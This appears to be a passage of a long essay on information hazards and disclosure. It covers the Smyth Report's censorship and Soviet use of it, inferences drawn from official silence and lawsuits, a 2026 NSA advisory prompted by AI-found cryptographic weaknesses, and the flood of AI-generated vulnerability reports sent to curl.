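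How long Stalin would have waited depends on what he would have heard instead. If the Americans had tested a bomb in the desert but never used one, Fuchs would have reported the success, and Stalin might have acted within months, as his reaction to Truman's announcement in 1950 suggests. If there had been no American bomb at all, he would have had neither proof nor a nuclear rival, and the project might have stayed in the laboratory for years. The time saved was therefore plausibly between a few months and several years, and much of the saving may have come from fear of the United States rather than from learning that a bomb was possible.

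Knowing that the bomb worked helped least with engineering and materials. It gave Soviet officials a reason to look for uranium, but no information about where to find it. It did not prevent the faults that shut down their first production reactor for a year, or help them enrich uranium, which they managed only in 1951. France knew that the hydrogen bomb worked, but still spent eight and a half years searching for a way to build one.

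The records are unlikely to yield a more exact figure. Kurchatov had to hide where his information came from, so he passed on stolen results as if they were his own ideas or the work of another Soviet group. His colleagues admired his intuition, and many learned only decades later how much of it had come from spies. Their memories therefore can't show which discoveries were their own. Stalin's decree is just as hard to interpret, because in the two weeks between the bombing and his signature, the American government published the Smyth Report, its official account of how it had made the bomb.

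## What did the Smyth Report give away, and who judged that it was safe?

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US War Department released a technical history of the atomic bomb project. Henry DeWolf Smyth, who chaired the physics department at Princeton, had written it, and people soon called it the Smyth Report. Its long official title was meant to be a subtitle. Wellerstein (2012) explains in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* that officials thought the real title, "Atomic Bombs", was so sensitive that they planned to stamp it on the cover at the last moment, but hardly anyone stamped it in the rush to release the report.

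Hiroshima had already shown that a bomb was possible, but the report also revealed which methods of producing the explosive material had worked. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, thought that anyone could soon piece together this general picture from the newspapers, and that he had to protect the details. He therefore released the general picture, which was an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms, and withheld the details, which were data hazards.

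### Why publish anything?

Smyth recalled that in the autumn of 1943 he discussed a public report with the physicist Arthur Compton and then with James Conant, a chemist who helped run the project. Conant and Vannevar Bush exchanged letters about it in March 1944. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, finds that these letters already contained the two main reasons for publishing.

Bush and Conant wanted citizens to know enough to make decisions about atomic energy. Smyth made this case in his preface, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Smyth Report* reproduces with Groves's foreword. Smyth wrote for engineers and scientists, who could then explain the bomb to everyone else.

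Groves wanted the report to set the limit on what people could say about the project. About 500,000 people had worked on it, and he feared that without a clear limit they would give away its secrets piece by piece. They could talk freely about anything in the report, but in his foreword he warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. He also asked Smyth to name more people, because scientists who felt overlooked might reveal secrets while claiming credit.

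Groves had learned from an earlier mistake at Hanford, the plutonium production site in Washington State. He had tried to stop the local press from printing anything, but reporters dug up a lot of information anyway. He found that reporters who got even a very limited story were usually satisfied with it.

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was doubtful about publishing the report. In his diary for 1 August 1945 (reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books, 2008), he wrote that they would all much prefer not to publish if they could be sure of preventing "reckless statements" by independent scientists. Groves, whom he considered very conservative, had concluded that publishing was the lesser evil.

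This argument depends on what would have happened without the report. Releasing a fact does little harm if it was about to leak anyway. Smyth believed that Groves had turned out to be right, but nobody can know what half a million people would have said if the government had published nothing.

### Writing the secrets down first

Smyth originally planned to write a complete account and remove the secrets later, once somebody had decided what they were. This required access to work that Groves normally kept in separate compartments. Smyth joked about "not being legally allowed to talk to myself" because of the security rules for his various projects, according to Graham (2025) in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*.

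The plan gave the censors an accurate text to cut, but it also gathered information that had been spread across several sites into one office in Princeton, where a thief could have found it. The army put bars on Smyth's windows, blocked his hallway door with a safe and kept an armed guard in the next room day and night.

In February 1945 Smyth sent his chapter on Los Alamos to Robert Oppenheimer, having already left out nearly all the numerical constants. By April he had learned that Groves and Conant had no objection to the nuclear physics but wanted him to remove the work on the design of the bomb itself. Groves also wanted to exclude the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, on the ground that an average scientist could hardly do such work without materials he could not get.

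The average scientist could not have used the information, but Groves was thinking about what secrecy could achieve. Other countries would soon work out the physics, so hiding it would gain little time, but they might need years to repeat the metallurgy. Smyth told Oppenheimer that he was "not entirely clear how this criterion should be applied".

Oppenheimer disliked the chapter and sent a list of corrections. Almost all of them concerned passages that the censors later removed.

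### The rules

Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Groves, drew up rules for what the report could include, and Conant approved them. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, reproduces the text. It contains three conditions:

1. The information was important for understanding the project as a whole, or was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
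2. Competent scientists already knew it, or could deduce or guess it from what they knew, given that the project had succeeded.
3. It had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs, or a group of 15 scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

Quist writes that information had to meet all three conditions. But the text he reproduces has "or" between the second and third, and Wellerstein reads the rules that way.

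The difference matters for a subject such as gaseous diffusion, which separates the useful kind of uranium by forcing a gas through fine barriers. The news that this had worked on an industrial scale clearly bore on bomb production, and no group of 15 could have discovered it in a college laboratory, so it fails the third condition. It could pass the second, because physicists already understood the principle and might guess that the Americans had used it. Smyth gave gaseous diffusion a whole chapter, so the censors seem to have followed the looser reading.

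The second condition also took into account what a foreign scientist could deduce after learning that the project had succeeded. Smyth and Tolman were already asking this in May 1945, two months before the first test. Late in July somebody changed "can be deduced" to "will surely be deduced", a much stricter standard. But Smyth's text was final by 31 July, so the new wording probably had little effect on it.

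With the third condition, Smyth and Tolman in effect imagined the Nth Country Experiment nearly twenty years before Livermore ran it. They did not recruit 15 scientists to see what the group could find out. Such a test would have taken up to a year, and a successful group would have learned the secret.

Instead, insiders estimated what outsiders could work out. Only people who knew how the bomb worked could tell which facts were important, but they were poor judges of which were obvious, because someone who has known an answer for years easily forgets how hard it was to find. Under the second condition, that mistake would lead a censor to release too much.

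### Who read it?

Tolman checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph against the rules. Two physicists in his office, Paul Fine and William Shurcliff, helped him edit and censor it. Groves then sent copies by courier to selected leaders of the project. Some had only a few hours to read the text, and many simply signed a statement that they were satisfied. Colonel Kenneth Nichols commanded the Manhattan District, the army organization that ran the project. He sent a detailed review, but some of his concerns were about how much credit people were getting.

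Stimson did not read the draft of the Smyth Report, which he described in his diary as about two hundred pages long and "manifestly so big that I cannot possibly read it now". He went over an outline and the rules, and listened to his advisers. He admitted that Groves's support for publication influenced him a great deal.

James Chadwick, the physicist who led the British scientists on the project, gave the nearest thing to an independent opinion. At a meeting on 2 August he could not understand why the Americans wanted to publish such a document, and reading it alarmed him. Groves and Conant persuaded him that a report might be needed "to maintain security of the really essential facts". Wellerstein writes that the British relented under pressure.

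President Truman heard the arguments for and against release and made the final decision on 9 August. Bush recalled in his memoirs that Truman stared at the ceiling, said he regretted having to make such decisions, and ordered the release.

Stimson and Truman decided to publish the report without studying the secrets themselves. This limited the number of people who knew the secrets in detail, but it also made the two men rely on the judgement of Groves, who had favoured publication from the start.

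### What the report contained

Even the contents page of Smyth (1945), *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, would have been useful to a government planning a bomb project. It lists two chapters on plutonium, one each on gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation of uranium, and one on the bomb.

| Subject | What Smyth described | What he left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | The principle and some basic calculations | How to make the barriers and prevent corrosion |
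| Plutonium | The physics of producing it in reactors | Most of the chemistry and metallurgy |
| The bomb | Basic design problems, and a vague account of the simplest design | Implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb |
| Management | Sites, committees, names and decisions | Criticism of the choice of Los Alamos |

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* also included Bush's estimate from December 1941 that the basic physics, engineering plans and pilot plants would cost four or five million dollars. The whole project cost about $2 billion, a figure that became public after Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Secrecy Unveiled* (2014). A foreign minister could see from the two numbers that the early research accounted for very little of the cost.

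The report's gaps are just as large. Wellerstein counted two paragraphs on Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources, and found that the chapter on the bomb hardly goes beyond April 1943. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz, whose dissertation he draws on, argued that the report led people to think physicists had built the bomb almost by themselves. She attributed this partly to the security rules and partly to Smyth's interests as a physicist. Chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters for years afterwards.

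### The missing sentence

Some products of nuclear fission absorb neutrons and can stop a chain reaction, an effect called poisoning. In the first edition of the report, which the army printed in August, Smyth wrote that an unforeseen poisoning effect "very nearly prevents operation of the Hanford piles" (reactors). Groves had considered this a borderline secret but let it through. He then had the sentence removed from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September.

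The American physicist Arnold Kramish examined the Russian translation in 1948. The translators said they had worked mainly from the Princeton edition, and he found other signs that they had. But the translation included, word for word, the sentence that had been deleted from that edition. Kramish concluded that at least one technically trained person in the Soviet Union had gone through the report in great detail, and that the Soviets certainly knew about the problem at Hanford.

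The British government's 1945 edition also contained the sentence, so the translators may have found it there rather than in the army's version, but they must still have compared two editions. Later writers have added that the deletion drew Soviet attention to the sentence and showed that it mattered. That is plausible, but a careful translator would restore a missing sentence even without suspecting censorship. Kramish's comparison is strong evidence that the translators noticed the sentence, but much weaker evidence that they learned anything from its removal.

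In 1962 Smyth listed the absorption of neutrons by xenon, which had nearly stopped the Hanford plant, among the major secrets he had not disclosed. This is true in that the report's sentence on the problem did not name xenon. But a reactor designer who read it would have known to expect serious trouble from some fission product, and could have started looking for which one.

### How the Soviets used it

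Soviet printers had set the translation of the Smyth Report in type by mid-November 1945, three months after the American release. It came out in January 1946, in about 30,000 copies. Lingua Hiroshima, a catalogue of books about the atomic bombings, lists the state railway press as the publisher. Scientists and engineers throughout the Soviet atomic project received it, and some consulted it when they ran into difficulties.

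The Soviet leadership already had better information from Klaus Fuchs and other spies, but Kurchatov had to hide where it came from. He could give the Smyth Report to anyone, so it may have been most useful to the Soviet project as a textbook for the thousands of people who were not allowed to see the stolen documents.

The writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalled having a copy of the report for two nights in a prison camp, and later lecturing on it to fellow prisoners in a Moscow cell. One of them, the biologist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, had been in prison for a year and knew nothing about the bomb, but could fill in some of what Solzhenitsyn had forgotten or not understood. Historians treat Solzhenitsyn's stories with caution. If this one is accurate, it supports the censors' belief that a competent scientist could deduce much of the physics.

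None of this evidence shows how much time the report saved. Smyth conceded in 1962 that continued secrecy might have delayed other countries by a few months, or even a year or two, but he no longer thought such a delay very important. He also pointed out that the United States had released no official information about the hydrogen bomb, yet the Soviets had built one quickly.

### Was it a mistake?

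Leo Szilard, who had once kept his own patent secret, was among the first critics. He attacked the report publicly in September 1945, though Wellerstein thinks he did so mainly to criticize Groves. Over the next few months, officials who had approved the report insisted that it revealed nothing important, while scientists close to the project thought it revealed a great deal. In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called its publication "a serious breach of security".

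Groves and his critics disagreed about which information was dangerous. Groves thought the engineering would delay a rival. His critics replied that the general picture was the valuable part, because anyone who knew which route to take would solve the detailed problems along the way.

Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist who worked on the French bomb, agreed with the critics on this point. He called the details in the report "invaluable" to any country starting atomic work, because nothing matters more in a large research programme than knowing in advance which approaches can succeed. He still thought publication had been wise on balance, since complete silence would have led to leaks.

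Smyth wrote that the discovery of spies in the project had removed any doubt he had about publishing. His argument is reasonable for the Soviet Union, which had already stolen much of what he described, but weaker for countries without a spy at Los Alamos. Smyth recognized that it also cannot justify the 1945 decision to publish, because the people who made that decision did not know about the spies.

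People still disagree about the report's purpose. Graham calls it a government misinformation campaign meant to make it harder for other countries to build a bomb, and thinks few readers noticed how much was missing. The physicist Frank von Hippel replied in a letter to the same magazine that the information was accurate, and that the censors had released what they thought they could not keep secret.

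The report's text supports von Hippel. Smyth wrote in the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* that secrecy had forced him to omit many interesting developments, and he opened the chapter on the bomb with another warning about security. But he rarely said what he had omitted. Wellerstein observes that the chapter on gaseous diffusion can look detailed to an untrained reader, although it contains almost nothing about how to build a plant.

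### Outsiders and the gaps

A group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had worked on radar and sonar during the war but not on the bomb, inadvertently tested what outsiders could work out. They held seminars on the physics behind the Smyth Report, turned their notes into a book, and submitted it for publication in 1946. Mark Goodman, whose father was the group's youngest member, wrote in a letter responding to Graham that security concerns delayed the book until 1948 and that somebody persuaded the group to drop its discussion of implosion. The censors had kept implosion out of the report, but these outsiders were writing about it within about a year. Goodman does not explain where they got the idea.

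By then the government had a more permanent system for deciding what to release. According to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, from the US Department of Energy's OSTI, Groves asked Tolman in November 1945 to draft a general policy. Tolman chose a committee of project scientists, including Oppenheimer. The committee considered releasing information on the ground that nobody could keep it secret, one of the main arguments for the Smyth Report, but decided that this was not a proper criterion.

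The committee also sorted the project's topics into those that officials could release at once, those they might release later and those they should keep secret. As Quist explains, the committee advised against giving reviewers the whole list, because anyone who read it would get an overall picture of the project. Each reviewer was to receive only the part he needed for his work.

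## Can a warning, a question or a silence reveal the danger?

People who guard a dangerous idea usually have to do something outsiders can see, such as withdrawing a paper or asking a court to ban an article, and outsiders can treat that act as evidence about the idea. The deletion of a sentence from the Smyth Report may have given Soviet readers a clue in this way, but nobody has shown that it did, and other cases are better documented.

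### The missing fission papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split spontaneously. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, went to the city's university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and the American journals had almost nothing on fission. The physicists who had been writing about it in 1939 had stopped. Flyorov concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb. He wrote to Igor Kurchatov, and in April to Stalin.

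He was right, but the same evidence would have misled him a year earlier. The systematic silence began in 1940, when the American government was spending very little on uranium and had not decided to build anything. The war had also given many physicists other work, such as radar.

How much a silence reveals depends on how often it would occur anyway. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret project, and a 90% chance that its journals would go quiet if it did. If the journals would go quiet only 5% of the time without a project, their silence raises the chance of one to 82%. If other war work would silence them 30% of the time, the chance rises only to 43%. If they would go quiet 90% of the time either way, the silence is no evidence and the chance stays at 20%.

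A censor can therefore hide a secret better by also keeping quiet about harmless subjects, but then whatever good the harmless papers would have done is lost. The American physicists could also have kept publishing dull papers under the familiar names.

Moscow already had the MAUD report when Stalin ordered a study of the uranium bomb that September, so it is hard to know how much Flyorov's letter contributed. A country with no spies in Britain or America might have had no clue except the missing papers.

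### Questions from officials

Officials can also reveal information by asking questions. In March 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* printed "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about a uranium bomb, which drew on what physicists had published before the secrecy began. Counterintelligence agents visited the editor, John Campbell, to find out where Cartmill had got his information, which gave Campbell good reason to think the story was close to something real. He later recalled persuading them to let him keep printing stories about atomic energy by arguing that readers would notice if he stopped. Campbell may have embellished the account, but he was right that a sudden silence could be noticed.

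### The hydrogen bomb in court

In 1979 the American government sued *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, to stop it from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training and no security clearance, had pieced together an account from published material, interviews and visits to weapons factories. His editors wanted to know whether it was accurate, so early that year they sent a draft to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check it.

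Almost any answer would have been informative. Correcting the draft's mistakes would have helped explain the bomb, and approving the draft would have implied that it was wrong or already public. Officials replied that the draft contained secrets and offered to rewrite it. The magazine refused. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, banned publication while the case, *United States v. Progressive*, went on. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

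Members of the cabinet swore that Morland's article would harm national security, which they would hardly have done if the design could not work. The ban kept the text from the public, but people could now see that a writer without a clearance had apparently found the secret in open sources. That suggested others could find it too, and some went looking. In May a researcher found a weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, where officials had declassified it by mistake. Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to Senator John Glenn that the government's court papers had confirmed sensitive facts, and the Department of Energy responded by classifying their letter. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed another amateur's account of the bomb. The government dropped the case the next day, and Morland's article came out in the November issue.

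The lawsuit was an imprecise signal. Morland later published a correction, so anyone who had taken the government's alarm as proof that the whole article was accurate would have copied his errors. The potential harm was also limited. Five countries had already tested hydrogen bombs, and nearly every other country would first have needed an atomic bomb.

If the officials had declined to comment on the draft, as they might have on any article, they would have confirmed nothing, but they could not have stopped publication. By suing, they confirmed the secret and still failed to protect it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) warn in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that trying to make information secret at a late stage can be counterproductive, because a public dispute draws attention to the information and shows which approaches experts fear most.

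### Warnings that gave people the idea

Lewis and colleagues also give two examples in which a public warning reportedly started a weapons programme. The first is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. They write that Japan inferred from this public repudiation that Western powers thought biological weapons were useful, and was inspired to develop and use its own.

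Lewis and colleagues give this account in half a sentence and rely on another writer for it. Histories of the Japanese programme usually attribute the reasoning to Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who led it. He argued that a weapon worth banning must be worth having, but he was looking for money and would have used any argument that helped. The idea was hardly new either, since German agents had infected enemy horses with disease in the First World War. The protocol may have done more to help Ishii persuade his superiors than to give him the idea.

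Their second example, for which the evidence is more direct, is that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme. A journalist in Kabul bought a computer that al-Qaeda had used and found a 1999 memo on it by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group. Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of such weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

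This is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, since the warnings contained no recipe. Al-Qaeda is not known to have produced a usable biological weapon, so the warnings also seem to have misled the group about how hard it is to make one.

Lewis and colleagues argue that the risk of publicizing a danger depends on who might misuse the information. If the likely misusers are a few capable governments, they probably know already or will soon find out, so a warning mostly helps defenders. If the likely misusers are numerous and unskilled, even an obvious idea is worth keeping quiet, because many of them would not have thought of it.

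### An unnamed weakness in encryption

In December 2026 the American government had to warn people about a danger to public-key cryptography that it did not want to describe. Public-key cryptography lets two computers set up a secret key over an open line, using calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. RSA, which dates from 1978, probably depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different problem and shorter keys, commonly of 256 bits. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published replacements, known as post-quantum algorithms, in 2024.

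The first hint came on 30 November, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a passage listing integer factorization, discrete logarithms and lattice problems among the fields to avoid. Those three underlie nearly all the public-key cryptography in use or planned, so the list gave an attacker little help in choosing a target. But the instruction suggested that Chen thought OpenAI's models might succeed.

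On the same day, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum algorithms. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steve Bellovin joked that using the attack would take a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe. Many people confused the attack with the secret discoveries the government announced two days later.

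On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and advises on protecting American ones, told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement that day, the NSA, the White House cyber office (ONCD) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) added that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Sabin (2026) pointed out in *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings* that the NSA identified neither the companies nor the algorithms. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, endorsed the advice.

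### Reading the guidance

The NSA also published technical guidance on what operators should look for in their systems. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the programming language Go, analysed it the same day. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". This was an inference, and he reached it roughly as follows:

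1. AI companies made the discoveries, and nobody mentioned progress in building quantum computers. The attack therefore probably runs on ordinary computers.
2. The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, two of the larger ones. That includes P-256, a 256-bit curve in wide use. Another item on the list covers Ed25519, which is about the same size.
3. The list also includes pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses curves of about 256 bits.
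4. The NSA still accepted P-384 and RSA with 3,072-bit keys as stopgaps, so those might be fine for now.
5. It also allowed a combination of old and new algorithms that it had previously advised against, apparently because that combination was the most widely available. This suggested that it was in a great hurry.

The security engineer Ryan Hurst, who trusts Valsorda's judgement, read the same list with less confidence. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, pointed out that earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, so he would have expected them again with or without a new attack. As with the silent journals, if the NSA would have published the same list anyway, the list is not evidence about the discovery. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, also noted that the NSA had not described the listed algorithms as broken, and that the agency approved none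 of them for national security systems.

Hurst's objection weakens the second, third and fourth steps, which point to particular curves. It does not explain the policy change in the fifth step, but that change is evidence of urgency, not of which algorithm is weak. Hurst suggested a simpler reason for the urgency, that AI is getting better at mathematics and government systems take a very long time to change.

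Bellovin, who described his evidence as tea leaves, thought some elliptic curves were no longer strong enough. Because RSA was still acceptable, he inferred that AI systems had made no progress on factoring, or perhaps had proved it hard. In the LessWrong forum post *NSA urges post-quantum cryptography ASAP*, orthonormal (2026) took the warning as fairly strong evidence of a far bigger result, that factoring or the elliptic-curve problem can be solved by a method whose running time grows only moderately with key length.

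Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, noticed that the algorithms the NSA approved in 2015 had all survived the attack, and suspected that the NSA had known of the weakness since then. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, by Koblitz and Menezes, had already examined theories about the odd wording and timing of the NSA's August 2015 statement on post-quantum cryptography. But according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the discovery was called new and valid by Ollie Whitehouse, technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. He may have meant new to the public, and if the NSA had secretly known of the weakness, it might not have told him.

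In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) initially took the guidance to imply a weakness in elliptic curves. He later added to the post that a reliable source had just told him P-256 was broken. He did not know the details, and warned that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet use the weakness against a real system. If the source had direct knowledge, this is much better evidence than the list. But Schneier did not identify the source, who might have been repeating Valsorda's conclusion, which had been circulating for a day.

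Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, as quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. He then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to Shostack (2026) in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*. Outsiders could not tell whether he knew something about RSA or had named both to avoid revealing which one was weak.

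### What the companies confirmed

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies named no algorithm, but they ruled some out by saying that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's work on lattices.

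They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They gave no reason for withholding the dates, but a rival who knew them could estimate how capable a model has to be to find the weaknesses. The word "separately" may have helped such a rival most, because two independent successes are less likely to be luck and suggest that any laboratory with a similar model has a good chance. The statement included no proof that would have let outsiders check the claim without learning the method, like the one researchers had provided for certain quantum circuits that March.

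The next day, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Geo News, reported that the NSA was considering much tighter controls. Two anonymous sources described proposals to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit how far commercial users could search for weaknesses, and let the NSA see significant findings first. They also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, a pause the joint statement had not mentioned. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

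Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, also cited an Axios report that the companies had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption. By 7 December, no official statement had named the weak algorithm.

### Too vague or too clear?

The agencies had good reasons to issue a warning. Adversaries can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a working attack, so a delay in switching exposes today's messages as well as future ones. Large organizations also change slowly. Hurst's example is DNSSEC, a security upgrade for the internet's address system. The White House told federal agencies to adopt it by December 2009, and almost seventeen years later some federal domains still lacked it. He thinks a public warning also helps equipment buyers, who can cite it when a procurement office asks why the contract must require a device whose algorithms can be changed.

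In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) argues that the government revealed too little. He says that people panic when they lack solid information, and that a rushed upgrade costs more than a planned one and can take down important systems. The announcement did alarm people, and Reuters reported a dramatic fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography. Soghoian complains that NIST (2026), which is responsible for the civilian standards, named no algorithm in its 3 December statement and did not seem to address the secret findings. He also says that, as he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

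Some of the alarm came from people reading too much into the warning. Soghoian reports that Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, made that complaint and called the matter a strategic priority, not an emergency. Bellovin pointed out that the NSA has secrets to protect for 75 years or more, while most people care little who reads their shopping history that far in the future.

Naming the algorithm would have made little difference to anyone who could switch to post-quantum methods at once. Valsorda and Hurst gave nearly the same advice even though they disagreed about what the NSA knew. Naming it would have mattered more to people who had to keep an older system running for a while and needed to know which one was safe. The NSA helped those people by recommending stopgaps, and Valsorda drew much of his evidence from that recommendation. Telling operators to replace everything would have revealed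 less, but many could not have done it in time.

After Valsorda published his analysis, an attacker had a plausible target whether or not the government confirmed it, so official vagueness mainly protected the method. That protection lasts only until somebody else finds the method. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not.

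The dates partly support his objection. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, and said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own vulnerable cryptography in the first half of 2027, and many other organizations will take longer. If a rival needs only three months to find the same weaknesses, it will find them before the repairs are done. But the models that found the weaknesses are unreleased, so rivals may be more than 90 days behind them.

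Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, supports careful disclosure of results, particularly when defenders need time to assess a discovery and respond (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she opposes slowing research, because cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it, and because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which cited her argument, also have an interest in continuing research. Her argument is strong where rivals are likely to make the same discovery soon, but if they are years behind, a pause could give defenders time to replace systems before anyone has an attack.

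OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. But under the proposed rule, the first outside evaluator of a new weakness would be the NSA, which breaks codes and might rather use the weakness than have it fixed. Soghoian notes that many cryptographers already distrust the agency. One of Reuters' sources said some cryptographers outside the United States have a more immediate worry, that the US government could classify their own work and forbid them to read it.

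## Must a software flaw be exploited to show that it is serious?

Most reports of a suspected software flaw go to the program's maintainers, who try to reproduce the problem, decide how serious it is and write a fix. To avoid guessing, they often ask for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is working code that shows an attacker could use the flaw. A good exploit shows that the danger is real, but it also works against anyone who still runs the faulty version.

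### What a description leaves out

A report can correctly identify a mistake in a program without showing that the mistake is dangerous. Maintainers need to know whether an attacker can trigger it. If a function fails on names longer than 100 characters, but another part of the program rejects every name longer than 50, an attacker can't make it fail. Maintainers also need to know what an attacker would gain. The same kind of mistake may only crash one program but let an attacker take over another, depending on details such as what the computer has in memory when the mistake is triggered. Reading the code often isn't enough to work out what an attacker could do.

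In October 2026 the developers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, fixed a flaw that made it keep using memory it had already released. They rated the flaw "high", the second most serious of their four levels. In *A UAF turned RCE* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, called the flaw one of the worst in curl for a long time and praised the report, which included a complete demonstration that anyone could repeat. According to The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026), a malicious server could trigger the flaw and, under strict conditions, run its own code on the user's computer.

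In his newsletter of 16 October 2026, Stenberg wrote that a real attack would need a long run of bad luck. He had expected half his readers to call the problem overstated and half to call it underrated. The demonstration proved that the worst outcome was possible, but someone still had to judge how likely it was.

A failed exploit is weaker evidence, because its author may only have lacked skill or time. Maintainers who always insisted on a working exploit would therefore leave some dangerous flaws unfixed. They often don't need one, because a programmer who can see a mistake can correct it. Stenberg (2026) estimated in the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, that each report takes hours or days to assess, but that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. The severity rating matters more afterwards, when users decide how urgently to install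 the new version.

### Reports without proof

Language models have made it easy to write a convincing description of a flaw that doesn't exist. In his slides, Stenberg debunks one such report, which was submitted to curl. The function it named did not exist, the crash it described did not happen, and its output from a debugger, a tool for examining a running program, was made up. Because fabricated evidence can look like proof, maintainers need a test they can run themselves rather than a transcript of someone else's test.

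Curl used to pay rewards for genuine vulnerabilities, which gave people a reason to send in anything that might qualify. LWN, a Linux news site, describes what Stenberg tried before curl ended the rewards in January 2026. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports until people stopped admitting it. He banned reporters who used AI, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

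Checking reports costs far more than generating them. The slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a software company, in which an AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each took $128,000 worth of engineers' time, not including any fixes.

By October, Stenberg was writing in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI-assisted reports were now typically accurate, though much too wordy. AI tools had improved and curl had stopped paying for reports, and it is hard to tell which did more to get rid of the invented ones. The workload still kept growing. The team was receiving three or four reports a week in September 2025 (*From suspicion to published curl CVE*, 2025), more than one a day by May 2026 (Stenberg, quoted in Willison, *The pressure*, 2026), and about ten a day by October 2026 (Stenberg's newsletter, 24 October 2026).

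In November, the curl project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that uses AI to search open-source software. They came with reproducers, which are tests that trigger a fault on the maintainers' own machines without necessarily showing an attack. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the team judged that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

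The reproducers helped to show that 41 of the problems were real, but not that they were dangerous. Stenberg thought they were mostly theoretical, the kind that no user had ever run into. Curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so the same team might have confirmed more of them as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

### From private report to publication

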